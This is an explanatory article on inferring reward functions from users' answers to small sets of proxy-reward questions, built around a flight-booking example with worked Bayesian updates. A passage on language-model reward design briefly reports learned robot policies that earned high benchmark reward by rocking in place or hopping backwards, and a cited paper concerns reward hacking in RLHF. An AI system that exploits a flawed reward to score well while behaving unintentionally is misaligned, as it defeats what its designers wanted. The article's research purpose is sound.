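# Updating beliefs over reward functions from answers to restricted sets of questions

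## Rewards, behaviour and the problem of asking about them

Reward learning is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to infer what a person wants from that person's behaviour, choices or answers. The result is a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. A machine can then try to maximise that number. People find reward functions hard to write down because the rule has to weigh everything that could matter in every situation the machine may meet. A system can instead hold a probability distribution over many possible reward functions, ask its user questions and revise the probabilities after each answer. The questions often use a small set of ready-made reward functions, while the distribution may cover a million. The user judges the ready-made ones by the behaviour they produce.

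### Policies, features and values

Reinforcement learning, the training of machines by reward, usually describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, and a reward function. It also has a fixed number of steps (the horizon), a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less, or both. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) call an MDP without its reward function a world model; other researchers call it an environment. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the total reward it collects on average, and a policy is optimal if no other has a higher value.

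Booking a flight is one of the smallest possible MDPs, with one state, one action for each flight on offer, and one reward before the episode ends. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah et al., 2018) uses a flight-shopping assistant as its illustration, which this section adapts with added details. The paper acknowledges that its method, built for tasks with many steps, is overkill for a one-step choice. The user cares about three features of a flight: the price in dollars, the number of stops, and whether it is a red-eye, meaning that at least one leg runs overnight. The true reward r*, which expresses what the user wants, gives these features the weights −1, −5 and −3, so the user would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid a red-eye. Flights A, B and C are on offer first, and D and E come up later.

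| Flight | Price | Stops | Red-eye | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | 1 | yes | −14 |
| B | $7 | 0 | yes | −10 |
| C | $8 | 1 | no | −13 |
| D | $6 | 0 | yes | −9 |
| E | $8 | 0 | no | −8 |

For example, the value of A is −6 − 5 − 3 = −14. This reward is linear in the features. If φ(s) lists the features of a state s and w lists the weights, then r(s) = w · φ(s), which multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results. Linearity is less restrictive than it seems, because the features can be as complicated as one likes. "Red-eye", for instance, summarises the times of several legs as a yes or a no. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, give this flexibility as one reason for keeping rewards linear, along with the fact that linear rewards are easy to interpret and their weights are easy to compute. A user who minds stops only at night would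 still need an extra feature that combines stops with time of day.

With a linear reward, a policy's behaviour matters only through the average totals of the features it produces. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, named these totals the feature expectations of the policy:

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]

Here s₀, s₁ and so on are the states the policy passes through, and E is the average over all random outcomes. The weights are the same at every step, so they factor out of the sum, and the value of the policy is w · μ(π). In the one-step flight choice, μ is the flight's list of features, which is (6, 1, 1) for A. A policy that chooses between A and C with equal probability has μ = (7, 1, 0.5) and a value of −13.5, halfway between the values of A and C.

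Policies with equal feature expectations have equal value under every reward that is linear in those features. Abbeel and Ng used this fact in an algorithm that imitates an expert by matching the expert's feature expectations. The algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert even if it never recovers the expert's reward.

### What a tuned reward leaves open

Suppose the user first writes the reward by hand and counts only price, (−1, 0, 0). The assistant picks A. The user sees that a nonstop flight is worth the extra dollar and adds a penalty for stops. With (−1, −5, 0) the assistant picks B, the right flight, so the user stops adjusting the reward. The red-eye weight is still zero because no red-eye has caused a mistake yet. When the assistant then has to choose between D and E, it buys D because it is cheaper, and the user gets a flight worth −9 when one worth −8 was available. The difference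 of 1 is the regret, the true reward lost by following the chosen policy instead of the best one.

Let s be the stop penalty and p the red-eye penalty, with the price weight fixed at −1. B beats A whenever s is more than 1, whatever the value of p, because both flights are red-eyes. B beats C whenever p is less than 1 + s. With s = 5, then, the assistant chooses B for any p below 6, but its choice between D and E changes at p = 2. Choosing B in the training environment, where the user checked what the assistant did, is therefore compatible with red-eye penalties well above and well below 2. The tuning established that B is a good choice among A, B and C, but not what to choose from other options, such as D and E in the test environment, where the assistant later has to act.

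Studies have found that most designers choose rewards by trial and error. Abbeel and Ng described people adjusting rewards by hand until the desired behaviour appeared. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) covers eight publications whose researchers explained how they designed their rewards. In all eight cases, they started with a linear reward and adjusted it by trial and error until the learned policy satisfied them. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) and found that 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward.

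They also watched 30 experts write reward functions. The task was a small grid world in which an agent should go hungry as little as possible and cannot eat while it is thirsty. Even in this task, 53% of the experts wrote rewards whose optimal policy differed significantly from what they intended. Part of the trouble was that the experts scored each state and action by how good it looked on its own, whereas the learning algorithm adds the scores up over time. In addition, 68% overfitted their reward to the learning algorithm or its settings, so it worked less well with others. That figure is about changing the algorithm rather than the environment, but the flight buyer's mistake is similar, because in both cases the reward passed the only check it was given.

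Language models now run much of this loop. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six published methods that propose a reward, train a policy on it, score the result and revise. In simulated walking and crawling tasks for a humanoid robot, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and two raters judged all nine unnatural. Two hand-scripted policies earned about as much by hopping while facing backwards or rocking in place. Both raters helped write the paper, so their ratings are weak evidence on finer points of style, but few people would call rocking in place walking. Automation makes the search faster, but a satisfactory score is still no proof that the policy behaves as intended.

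### From demonstrations to questions

The alternative is to reason backwards, from what people do to what they want. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem of finding the reward from demonstrations of optimal behaviour. They met a difficulty they called degeneracy, in which a large set of rewards all make the observed behaviour optimal. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that some differences among those rewards never change the best policy. Others do change it, though perhaps only in states that the demonstrations never reached. In 2017 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied the backwards reasoning to the reward that a designer writes. Inverse reward design treats this written reward as a proxy, and as evidence about the true reward only in the environment for which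 the designer wrote it. Their example is a robot whose designer had grass and dirt in mind and which later meets lava. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the robot should not trust the weight it has. They expected follow-up questions to the designer to be key to using this uncertainty. Mindermann and colleagues built a method around such questions, called active inverse reward design. In July 2018 the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley (CHAI, 2018) reported that two of its researchers had presented the method at a workshop.

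They added questions about behaviour that the user would never have settled for. Someone who knows only that the user settled on B cannot tell whether the user prefers a cheap red-eye or a more expensive daytime flight. If B is removed and the user must choose between A and C, the answer is direct evidence of that preference, because those two flights differ only in the overnight leg and in $2. D and E differ in exactly the same way. No comparison of this kind would help the robot with lava, because its training environment contains none.

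### A large belief and a small pool

The system's belief is a probability distribution over the true reward space, the set of all reward functions it considers possible. This distribution is called the prior before the user has answered any questions and the posterior afterwards. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by multiplying the prior probability of each reward function by the probability that a user with that reward function would have given the observed answer, then rescaling so that the total is 1. The probability of the answer comes from an answer model, which is an assumption about how users choose.

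A prior can include earlier knowledge. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) build a prior from a person's demonstrations to a robot arm. It is confident about the features the person taught well, flat on those they neglected, and concentrated near zero on features irrelevant to the task. In simulation, it beat the standard starting point by up to 30.8% when there were few questions.

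The questions, or queries, come from a different set called the proxy pool, a limited collection of proxy rewards. Each query offers the user a few of these proxies to choose from. In Mindermann and colleagues' experiments on choosing such queries, the pool held 100 proxies, while the belief ranged over a million possible true rewards. The pool's size matters because the system has to work out a policy for every proxy it may ask about. Enlarging the true reward space takes less computation, since scoring known behaviour under one more possible reward requires no new planning.

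The proxy rewards in the queries and the true rewards under consideration need not overlap. The user picks a proxy for the behaviour it produces in the training environment, and the belief update uses only that behaviour, not the proxy's weights. The proxies can even be simpler than the rewards under consideration. In one experiment with simulated users, the queries contained only linear rewards, and the system still inferred true rewards with hundreds of terms for interactions between features.

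For the flights, a pool of three proxies is enough. The table gives the score of each flight under each proxy.

| Proxy weights (price, stops, red-eye) | A | B | C | Flight selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0, 0) | −6 | −7 | −8 | A |
| (−1, −5, 0) | −11 | −7 | −13 | B |
| (−1, 0, −3) | −9 | −10 | −8 | C |

The true reward, (−1, −5, −3), is not in the pool. The user prefers the proxy that selects C to the one that selects A, because C is worth −13 and A is worth −14. Both flights have one stop, so this choice does not imply that the user considers stops harmless, even though the chosen proxy gives them a weight of zero.

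To keep the calculations short, suppose the system already knows the price and stop weights and gives equal odds to a red-eye penalty p of 0 or 3. The true reward space then has two members, (−1, −5, 0) and (−1, −5, −3), and only the first is in the pool. B is the best of the first three flights under both, so a user who always picks the best flight picks B either way, and the odds stay even. A choice between only A and C does separate the two cases, because A scores −11 and C scores −13 if p is 0, while A scores −14 and C still scores −13 if p is 3.

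With even odds, D is worth −7.5 on average and E is worth −8, so a system that chooses by average value buys D, the wrong flight for this user. E has the higher average once the probability of p = 3 passes two-thirds. An answer four times as likely from a user with p = 3 as from a user with p = 0 would be enough to switch the choice to E, since it raises that probability from 0.5 to 0.8.

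## How a limited set of rewards is turned into questions

A flight assistant could learn about its user by showing two flights and asking which is better, by watching the user book one, or by offering two proxy rewards and letting the user pick. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives all three the same form. Each has a choice set, the options the person could have picked, and a grounding function, which maps each option to behaviour of the machine. The mapping is needed because a reward function scores behaviour, while an option may be a spoken instruction, a press of the off switch or a list of weights.

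| Form | Choice set | What each option maps to |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Two trajectories | The trajectory itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could perform | The trajectory itself |
| Proxy reward | The proxies on offer | The trajectories the machine produces in the training environment when it optimises that proxy |

A trajectory is one complete run of states and actions, which in the flight choice is just the purchase of one flight.

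A user who never makes mistakes picks the option whose behaviour earns the most true reward, so each answer gives a set of inequalities. If such a user prefers C to A, then −8 − s ≥ −6 − s − p, where s and p are the penalties for a stop and a red-eye. The s terms cancel, so p is at least 2. The conclusion is the same whether the assistant showed the two flights or the two proxies that select them.

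Someone who compares two trajectories sees both, but someone who gives a demonstration never sees a list of the alternatives. Jeon and colleagues call the first kind of choice set explicit and the second implicit. An implicit set can be enormous, since nobody has to list it, but the system has to guess which alternatives the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) found that a wrong guess can lead the system to believe the opposite of what it should.

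Inverse reward design also has an implicit choice set, which is all the rewards the designer might have written. To compare the written reward with the alternatives, the system must plan separately for each one to work out what it would have achieved. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had to approximate this comparison, for instance with a finite sample of alternatives. Mindermann and colleagues turned the process into a series of queries, each with a short, explicit choice set. The user can inspect every option, and the system compares the chosen behaviour only with the few others on the list.

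### Building the proxy pool

Mindermann and colleagues draw the pool of proxy rewards at random before asking any questions. Each proxy in their experiments is a list of 20 weights between −9 and 9. For each proxy, they compute a policy in the training environment and store a sample of its trajectories. Every later multiple-choice query reuses these trajectories, so the system does no planning while the user waits.

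If the possible true rewards are linear in the features, the system can score each proxy using only the feature expectations of its policy. Scoring 100 proxies under a million possible true rewards then takes 100 million short dot products, which an ordinary computer finishes in seconds.

The pool can leave out most proxies because many rewards lead to the same best policy. This degeneracy, which was a problem for Ng and Russell, is useful here. Suppose a pool for the flight example fixes the price weight at −1 and draws s and p uniformly between 0 and 9. These infinitely many proxies lead to only three different flights.

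| Flight selected | Penalties that lead to it | Share of proxies |
|---|---|---|
| A | s below 1 and p below 2 | 2.5% |
| B | s above 1 and p below 1 + s | 58.6% |
| C | p above 2 and above 1 + s | 38.9% |

Three well-chosen proxies are enough to cover every behaviour, but random draws often leave one out, most likely A. A pool of ten random proxies has a 78% chance of containing none that selects A, and a pool of 100 still has an 8% chance. Without A, the only informative query is B against C. A careful user with s = 5 picks B whether p is 0 or 3, so the assistant needs a query that includes A to learn whether to buy D or E later.

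A pool can also fail, even if it includes the true reward, when all its members lead to the same choice. For example, flight B scores highest under each of the proxies (−1, −5, −3), (−1, −5, 0) and (−1, −8, −2), the first of which is the true reward. Every option in a query built from them is flight B, so the answer reveals nothing.

### How many behaviours there are to ask about

Planning researchers have counted the distinct behaviours in larger tasks, where nobody can read them off a table. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, call a policy nondominated if it is optimal for at least one of the rewards under consideration. When the rewards are weighted sums, *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) calls the set of these policies the "convex hull".

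The name comes from a picture in which each policy is a point, with its feature expectations as coordinates. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the points a machine can reach form a polytope, a solid with flat sides and finitely many corners. Any linear reward is highest at a corner, possibly tied with other points. The three flights are the corners of a triangle, and policies that choose among them at random are the other points in the triangle.

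Some sensible behaviour lies away from the corners. Suppose three daytime flights cost $6 with two stops, $9 with one stop and $10 with none. The middle flight beats the cheapest one only if avoiding a stop is worth more than $3 to the user, and it beats the nonstop one only if avoiding a stop is worth less than $1. No linear reward that favours low prices can meet both conditions, so the middle flight cannot appear in a query made of such proxies. But it is the best flight for someone who hardly minds one stop and hates two. The system can still learn about nonlinear preferences from queries with linear proxies, but only through the behaviours those proxies produce.

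Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, give the upper limit on the number of corners as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states, which is about 5 × 10⁴⁴ for 5 actions and 64 states. The counts in practice are far lower. Regan and Boutilier's randomly generated problems with 64 states averaged about 2, 10, 760 and 6,116 nondominated policies for rewards with two, four, six and eight dimensions. The number of states mattered much less. With a two-attribute reward, the average rose only from 3.5 to 11 as the number of states went from 4 to 64. Oh and Kim, however, counted an average of 10,697 in their problems with 64 states and a four-dimensional reward, so the number of dimensions alone does not predict the count.

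A small subset of the policies is often enough for a good approximation. Regan and Boutilier wanted to compute the minimax regret, the smallest worst-case regret that any policy can guarantee. With 256 states and six reward dimensions, 500 policies brought the error below 2%. Finding them took less than two hours, and a system could do this before interacting with its user. In Oh and Kim's tests on the problems with 10,697 policies, the same search method needed 56 to get within 10%.

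These results suggest that small pools are reasonable, but they do not prove it. The search adds policies that improve on those it already has, while Mindermann and colleagues draw proxies at random. A set that is good for limiting regret may also lack the inferior behaviour needed to tell two kinds of user apart. The 2018 flight experiments offered 100 flights. Even if every flight were equally likely to be optimal under a random proxy, 100 proxies would have only about 63 different optimal flights on average.

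Other methods replace the pool during learning. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) samples rewards from the current belief, plans for each and uses the resulting policies as candidates. The candidates reflect what the system has learned, but the system has to plan between questions. To reduce this planning, it updates the candidates only at intervals and starts from earlier policies. More recent systems get their proxies from language models. In *ICPL* (2024), a language model writes several reward functions and the system trains an agent on each. A ranking of videos then identifies the best and worst reward functions, which the model receives as examples for its next batch. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), which is applied to a racing game, adds a filter that discards weak proposals before training.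 A second model compares the trained agents in pairs, and a person comments on the winner. Both systems search for one good reward, so they have less use for behaviour that is only informative.

### Choosing from a short list

The simplest query, which Mindermann and colleagues call a discrete query, offers K proxies from the pool. A pool of 100 proxies yields 4,950 pairs and about 75 million sets of five.

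Small queries can reveal information that one large query cannot. If a user who makes no mistakes chooses once from all n proxies, there are n possible outcomes, and the system learns only which proxy is best. Pairwise queries can recover the whole ordering, and n items have up to n! orderings. For the three flights, there are 3 possible choices and up to 6 orderings. If the system learns that B is best, it can infer that s is above 1 and p is below 1 + s. If it learns the full order, B then C then A, it can also infer that p is above 2, and the assistant should switch from D to E when p reaches 2.

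Larger pools have far fewer than n! possible orderings, because the value of every behaviour depends on the same few weights. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) treats items as points in d-dimensional space, which a person ranks by their distance from an ideal point. Rankings by a weighted sum of features fall under the same model. All n! orderings are possible only if n is at most d + 1. Beyond that, the number grows roughly as n²ᵈ. For 100 proxies and 20 features, the paper's formula gives fewer than 10⁵⁶ orderings, whereas 100! is about 10¹⁵⁸.

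Even 10⁵⁶ is far more than a user could sort through. Mindermann and colleagues asked 20 queries per experiment. Twenty answers to pairwise queries can single out one reward from at most 2²⁰, or about a million, and only if every answer halves the remaining possibilities. Jamieson and Nowak showed that a method that skips comparisons whose answers follow from earlier ones can find a complete ordering with, on average, a number of comparisons proportional to d log n. Comparisons picked at random would have to cover almost all of the pairs. Their basic result assumes that the answers never contradict each other, and a version that tolerates errors needs more questions. The flight buyer's assistant needs only A's position relative to C, not a complete ordering.

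A query with more options has more possible answers, so each answer can give more information, but the user has to compare more behaviours. When Mindermann and colleagues compared query sizes, they assumed that larger queries do not make answers worse, an assumption they called unrealistic.

### Setting some weights and fixing the rest

Even two options can be hard to compare if their weights differ on many features, because some differences favour one option and some the other. Mindermann and colleagues therefore designed a second type, the feature query. The user sets K of the D weights, and the query fixes the other D − K. The choice set is every reward with those fixed values. The researchers imagined an interface with sliders, where the user moves a weight and watches the behaviour change.

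For the flights, suppose the red-eye weight is free, the price weight is −1 and the stop weight is 0. As the user raises the red-eye penalty from zero, the assistant selects A at first and switches to C when the penalty passes 2. The user prefers C, so they leave the slider somewhere above 2. This is equivalent to the earlier choice between A and C. If the query instead sets the stop weight to −5, its true value, the assistant selects B for penalties below 6 and C for penalties above 6. The user leaves the slider somewhere below 6, and the system cannot tell a user with p = 3 from one with p = 0. The fixed weights are part of the question, and in this example the question is more informative with a stop weight of 0 than with the true value.

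This also explains why the query needs fixed weights. Without them, the assistant could not select a flight, and the user would have to state a trade-off in the abstract. Mindermann and colleagues wanted users to be able to answer every query by looking at trajectories.

Estimating how informative a feature query is likely to be requires a finite list of possible answers. The system therefore uses nine values for one free weight, five each for two, or three each for three, which gives 9, 25 or 27 rewards. The slider itself can have finer steps. Because the fixed weights can take any value, feature queries can include rewards outside the pool, but the system then has to plan during the questioning. In the small environments tested in 2018, even the most computationally demanding settings took only a few seconds per query on one graphics processor.

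Harder tasks do not allow this. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), Muslimani, Du and colleagues had 11 practitioners set the eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander. Training a new lander after each change would have taken too long, so the participants saw how their weights scored recorded landings. They made between 44 and 50 adjustments on average. Agents trained on the final rewards touched down on the landing pad in 63% of runs if the participant had also seen a running score of how well their weights agreed with an expert's preferences, and in 20% otherwise. A feature query asks for one to three weights instead of eight, which ought to be easier, but Mindermann and colleagues used only simulated users, so they could not check whether people find it easier.

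### Why not simply show trajectories?

Mindermann and colleagues had several reasons to ask about rewards, even though the system could show only trajectories if users judge proxies by the behaviour they produce. The space of rewards is usually much smaller and better organised than the space of trajectories, so good queries are easier to find. A trajectory that is optimal for some reward is also easier to understand than a random one. Feature queries can cover hundreds of rewards at once without overwhelming the user, and a user who understands the features may set the weights directly, without studying any trajectories.

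The last of these is doubtful. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) asked 11 practitioners which of two written reward functions better fitted an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, shown with videos. The task used the hungry-and-thirsty grid world in which Booth and colleagues had watched experts write poor rewards. From the reward functions alone, participants chose the one that produced the better policy 65% of the time, and 55% of them did no better than chance. When they also saw a score for how well each reward agreed with the ranking, they were right at least 93% of the time. One participant found it hard to "just look at the reward function and guess what will happen". The study is small, but if practitioners struggle to predict behaviour from a handful of weights, ordinary users should not be asked to, which supports the rule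 that behaviour must be enough to answer every query.

Showing behaviour is harder when outcomes are random, because a proxy then maps to a distribution of trajectories. The same paper gives a toy example of a car that drives safely in 90% of runs and crashes in 10%. Most people would rather leave the car parked, but someone who watches a single run will probably see a safe drive. The user needs to see enough runs, or a summary of them, to judge the policy.

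Each new proxy also requires planning, because it needs its own policy, whereas a trajectory query can reuse runs that the machine has already recorded. Planning for a choice among 100 flights just means picking the one with the highest score, and for a 10-by-10 grid it is still quick. For a robot or a racing game, each proxy needs a full training run, so the size of the pool depends on how many runs the designers have the resources to do.

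## How an answer changes the belief

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues based their answer model on the assumption that a designer is more likely to choose a proxy if it leads to behaviour in the training environment that scores higher under the true reward. The designer is therefore equally likely to choose either of two proxies that lead the assistant to buy the same flight in that environment.

### The answer model

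Let V_r(w) be the value, under a possible true reward r, of the behaviour that proxy w produces in the training environment. If a query Q offers several proxies, the probability that the user picks w is

P(w | r, Q) = exp(β V_r(w)) / Σ exp(β V_r(w′))

where the sum runs over every proxy w′ in Q. The exponentials turn values into positive numbers, and dividing by their sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rationality parameter β says how reliably the user picks the better option. At β = 0 all options are equally likely, and as β grows the best one becomes almost certain. With two options and β = 1, the flight buyer picks the better flight 73% of the time if it is worth $1 more, and 88% of the time if it is worth $2 more.

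Only differences in reward between the options affect the update. A $10 booking fee on every flight, for example, would multiply every exponential by the same factor, which cancels. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this for any constant shift in the features. A reward function therefore becomes more probable only if it rates the chosen behaviour highly compared with the other options.

### The posterior and the log odds

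After answers w₁ to w_t to queries Q₁ to Q_t, Bayes' rule gives

P(r | answers) ∝ P(r) × P(w₁ | r, Q₁) × … × P(w_t | r, Q_t)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Multiplying the answer probabilities assumes that, for a given true reward, a mistake on one query doesn't change the probability of a mistake on another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes the same assumption about a designer who writes a separate proxy reward for each of several environments.

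To compare two possible rewards, r and r′, it helps to take logarithms. Let Z_r(Q) be the sum in the answer model, called the normalising sum. An answer w then changes the log odds of r against r′ by

β [V_r(w) − V_r′(w)] − [log Z_r(Q) − log Z_r′(Q)]

The values of w measure how good the chosen behaviour is under each reward. The Z terms correct for how good the whole set of options is under each reward. Changes from successive answers add up, and their order doesn't matter.

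The normalising sum covers only the proxies in the query, perhaps two or five, but the answer updates the posterior over the whole space of true rewards. One choice between two proxies can therefore change the probability of all million rewards in that space.

### Two answers worked through

The flight assistant assigns equal probability to a red-eye penalty p of 0 and of 3, and it already knows the other weights. Suppose β = 1 and the query offers all three flights.

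| Flight | Value if p = 0 | Probability of choice if p = 0 | Value if p = 3 | Probability of choice if p = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −11 | 0.018 | −14 | 0.017 |
| B | −7 | 0.980 | −10 | 0.936 |
| C | −13 | 0.002 | −13 | 0.047 |

The probabilities are easiest to compute relative to B. If p = 0, A is worth 4 less than B and C is worth 6 less, so the sum is 1 + e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶ = 1.021 and the probability of B is 1/1.021 = 0.980. If p = 3, A is still worth 4 less, but C is now only 3 behind. The sum rises to 1 + e⁻⁴ + e⁻³ = 1.068, and the probability of B falls to 0.936. When the user chooses B, Bayes' rule gives

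P(p = 3 | B) = (0.5 × 0.936) / (0.5 × 0.936 + 0.5 × 0.980) = 0.489

The probability has moved from 0.5 to 0.489, and in the wrong direction, since this user's penalty is 3. Now suppose that the query offers only A and C, and the user chooses C. If p = 0, C is worth 2 less than A, so the probability of C is 1/(1 + e²) = 0.119. If p = 3, C is worth 1 more, and the probability is 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.731. Then

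P(p = 3 | C) = (0.5 × 0.731) / (0.5 × 0.731 + 0.5 × 0.119) = 0.860

This is above two-thirds, the threshold at which the assistant switches from D to E. D is now worth −8.58 on average and E is worth −8, so the assistant buys E, the right flight.

The smaller question is more useful because its answer is harder to predict without knowing p. Both kinds of user nearly always choose B when it is offered, but they usually choose differently from each other when it isn't.

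The larger query could have been more informative. If the user had picked C from all three flights, the probability of p = 3 would have risen to 0.950, but a user with p = 3 makes that choice less than 5% of the time. The smaller query can mislead the assistant, since the same user picks A over C 27% of the time. That answer would lower the probability of p = 3 to 0.234, and the assistant would keep buying D until further answers corrected its belief.

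Choosing C over A adds 1.81 to the log odds of p = 3, although C is worth −13 whatever p is. The whole change comes from the normalising sum. The evidence is that the user turned down A, which would have been the better flight if p were 0.

The sum must therefore include only the options the user was offered. If a program summed over the whole pool by mistake, it would treat the choice of C over A as if the user had also turned down B, and would raise the probability of p = 3 to 0.950 instead of 0.860. If the user chose A, the program would compute 0.489 instead of 0.234 and miss nearly all of the evidence.

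Mindermann and colleagues found a similar advantage for small queries in simulation. They drew queries of various sizes at random and compared them with full inverse reward design, in which the user chooses from every proxy at once. Smaller queries gave better results in new environments after as few as five queries, although larger ones did better on the first query. The flight example skips this early stage by assuming that the assistant already knows the stop weight. If the assistant didn't know that weight, it would learn a lot from seeing the user choose B.

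### Why the sum is expensive without queries

In one-shot inverse reward design, every proxy the designer might have written adds a term to the normalising sum, and each term requires planning. If the weights can take any value, there are infinitely many terms.

*MCMC for doubly-intractable distributions* (Murray, Ghahramani and MacKay, 2012) named this kind of problem. Bayesian posteriors usually contain one constant that nobody can calculate, the total probability of the data. Common sampling methods avoid it by comparing two candidates at a time, because the constant is the same for both and cancels. The normalising sum does not cancel, because it differs from one candidate reward to the next. Sampling therefore requires an infeasible calculation at each of its many steps.

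The update has to include the sum. Without it, choosing C over A would leave the flight assistant's odds unchanged, because C is worth the same for both values of p. Choosing B from all three flights would cut the probability of p = 3 to 0.047, only because B is a red-eye and is worth less when p = 3 than under the other value.

Murray and colleagues avoided the problem for some models with a method they called the exchange algorithm. At each step, the program draws imaginary data from the model with the proposed parameters and uses it to estimate the ratio of the two sums. The sampler is still correct even though the ratio is estimated. The method only works if the program can draw the imaginary data exactly. For reward design, that means drawing the proxy that a designer with the proposed reward would have written, which is hard for the same reason as computing the sum, because both require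 planning for all those proxies.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximated the sum in two ways. The first used a random sample of proxies, and they found it helped to add the candidate true reward to the sample. The second summed over the trajectories possible in the environment instead of over proxies, which turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. This method computes the average features of the behavior the written proxy would produce, then treats them as if they came from β expert demonstrations. A higher β, meaning more trust in the designer, therefore counts as more demonstrations. In simulation, both versions made a robot less likely to drive into lava.

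A short query needs no approximation. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* describes the sum as intractable unless the proxy space is small and finite, and a query of five proxies is both. A proxy's behaviour does not depend on the true reward, so the same stored trajectories can be used for every reward under consideration. Updating a million probabilities after a choice among five proxies then takes five million exponentials, and rescaling the posterior takes a sum over the million rewards. Neither step requires planning. One-shot inverse reward design with a million proxies would need a million policies and 10¹² terms. Mindermann and colleagues had to reduce the true reward space to 10,000 to run the exact one-shot version.

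### Listing every reward

The simplest way to store the posterior is a list with one probability per reward. Mindermann and colleagues drew a million weight vectors at random, gave them equal prior probability and updated every probability after each answer. They chose a finite list so that errors from approximate inference would not affect their comparison of queries. They used only 5,000 samples from this posterior to choose each query, and reported that far fewer worked as well.

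The posterior is exact for that list, but the list contains only a small sample of the possible weights. With 20 features, even a grid with two values per weight would have 2²⁰ points, slightly more than a million. In the experiments, the true reward was always on the list, but a real user's reward almost certainly would not be. The system could then only assign probability to rewards that predict similar answers. A finer list is practical with three features but not with 20, because doubling the number of values per weight would multiply the list's length by 2²⁰.

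### Sampling from the posterior

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) doesn't require a list of every possible reward. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) describes a procedure that starts with a random reward, then repeatedly proposes a random neighbour and moves there with a probability set by a suitable rule. The chain then visits each reward in proportion to its posterior probability. The program needs only the ratio of two rewards' probabilities, so it doesn't have to compute a total over all rewards.

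In the flight example, after the user chooses C over A, p = 3 is 6.1 times as probable as p = 0. A common rule always accepts a move to a more probable reward and accepts the reverse move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two rewards' probabilities, here 1/6.1. A chain that follows this rule spends 86% of its time at p = 3, which matches the exact probability of p = 3.

Sampling is slow when the data are demonstrations. The chain proposes a new reward at every step, and for each one the program has to solve a planning problem to judge how likely an expert with that reward was to take some action. According to *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019), researchers typically used these methods only for low-dimensional problems, often with a few hand-made features. The paper proposes learning from preferences instead, to handle tasks with image inputs. Comparing known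 trajectories requires no planning, and neither do proxy queries with stored behaviour.

*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reduces the cost for demonstrations with a method called ValueWalk. It samples Q-values rather than rewards. The Q-value of an action is the total reward from taking it and acting optimally afterwards. Going from rewards to Q-values requires planning, but the way back is short:

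R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ E[ max Q*(s′, a′) ]

The reward R for action a in state s is its Q-value minus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the next state s′, averaged over the possible next states. ValueWalk still has to run a long chain, and a system that asks questions may have to run one after every answer. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restarted the sampling each time, with 100 warm-up steps and 200 samples. It also tried variational inference, a faster method that fits a simple distribution to the posterior, but found the method's uncertainty estimates too unreliable for choosing questions.

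### Beliefs over neural reward models

A neural network can represent rewards that no short list of features captures, but it has thousands of weights or more, too many to enumerate their possible values. Mindermann and colleagues suggested sharing all layers except the last between the possible rewards. Each reward is then a list of final-layer weights, and the shared layers act as the features. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) also treats the final-layer weights as random, in a model for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training language models on people's preferences. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) instead uses a network that takes example preferences as input and directly outputs a distribution over the probability that one response beats another. This distribution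 describes one comparison at a time, whereas the posterior described so far is over the reward function behind all comparisons.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, keep a belief about the whole network but allow it to vary in only 200 directions. Their method, PreferenceEKF, first trains the network briefly on eight answered comparisons and records how the weights move. From this record it extracts the 200 main directions of movement. The belief is a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution, over positions along those directions. After each answer, an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects, updates the belief in three steps:

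1. Predict the probability of the answer from the current average network, using the same answer model as for a query with two options.
2. Replace the curved relation between weights and probability with a straight line near that average.
3. Shift the average in proportion to the prediction error, and narrow the distribution in the directions that the answer informs.

The filter needs only the latest answer, while the methods that Zhou and Biyik compared it with go back over all the earlier ones.

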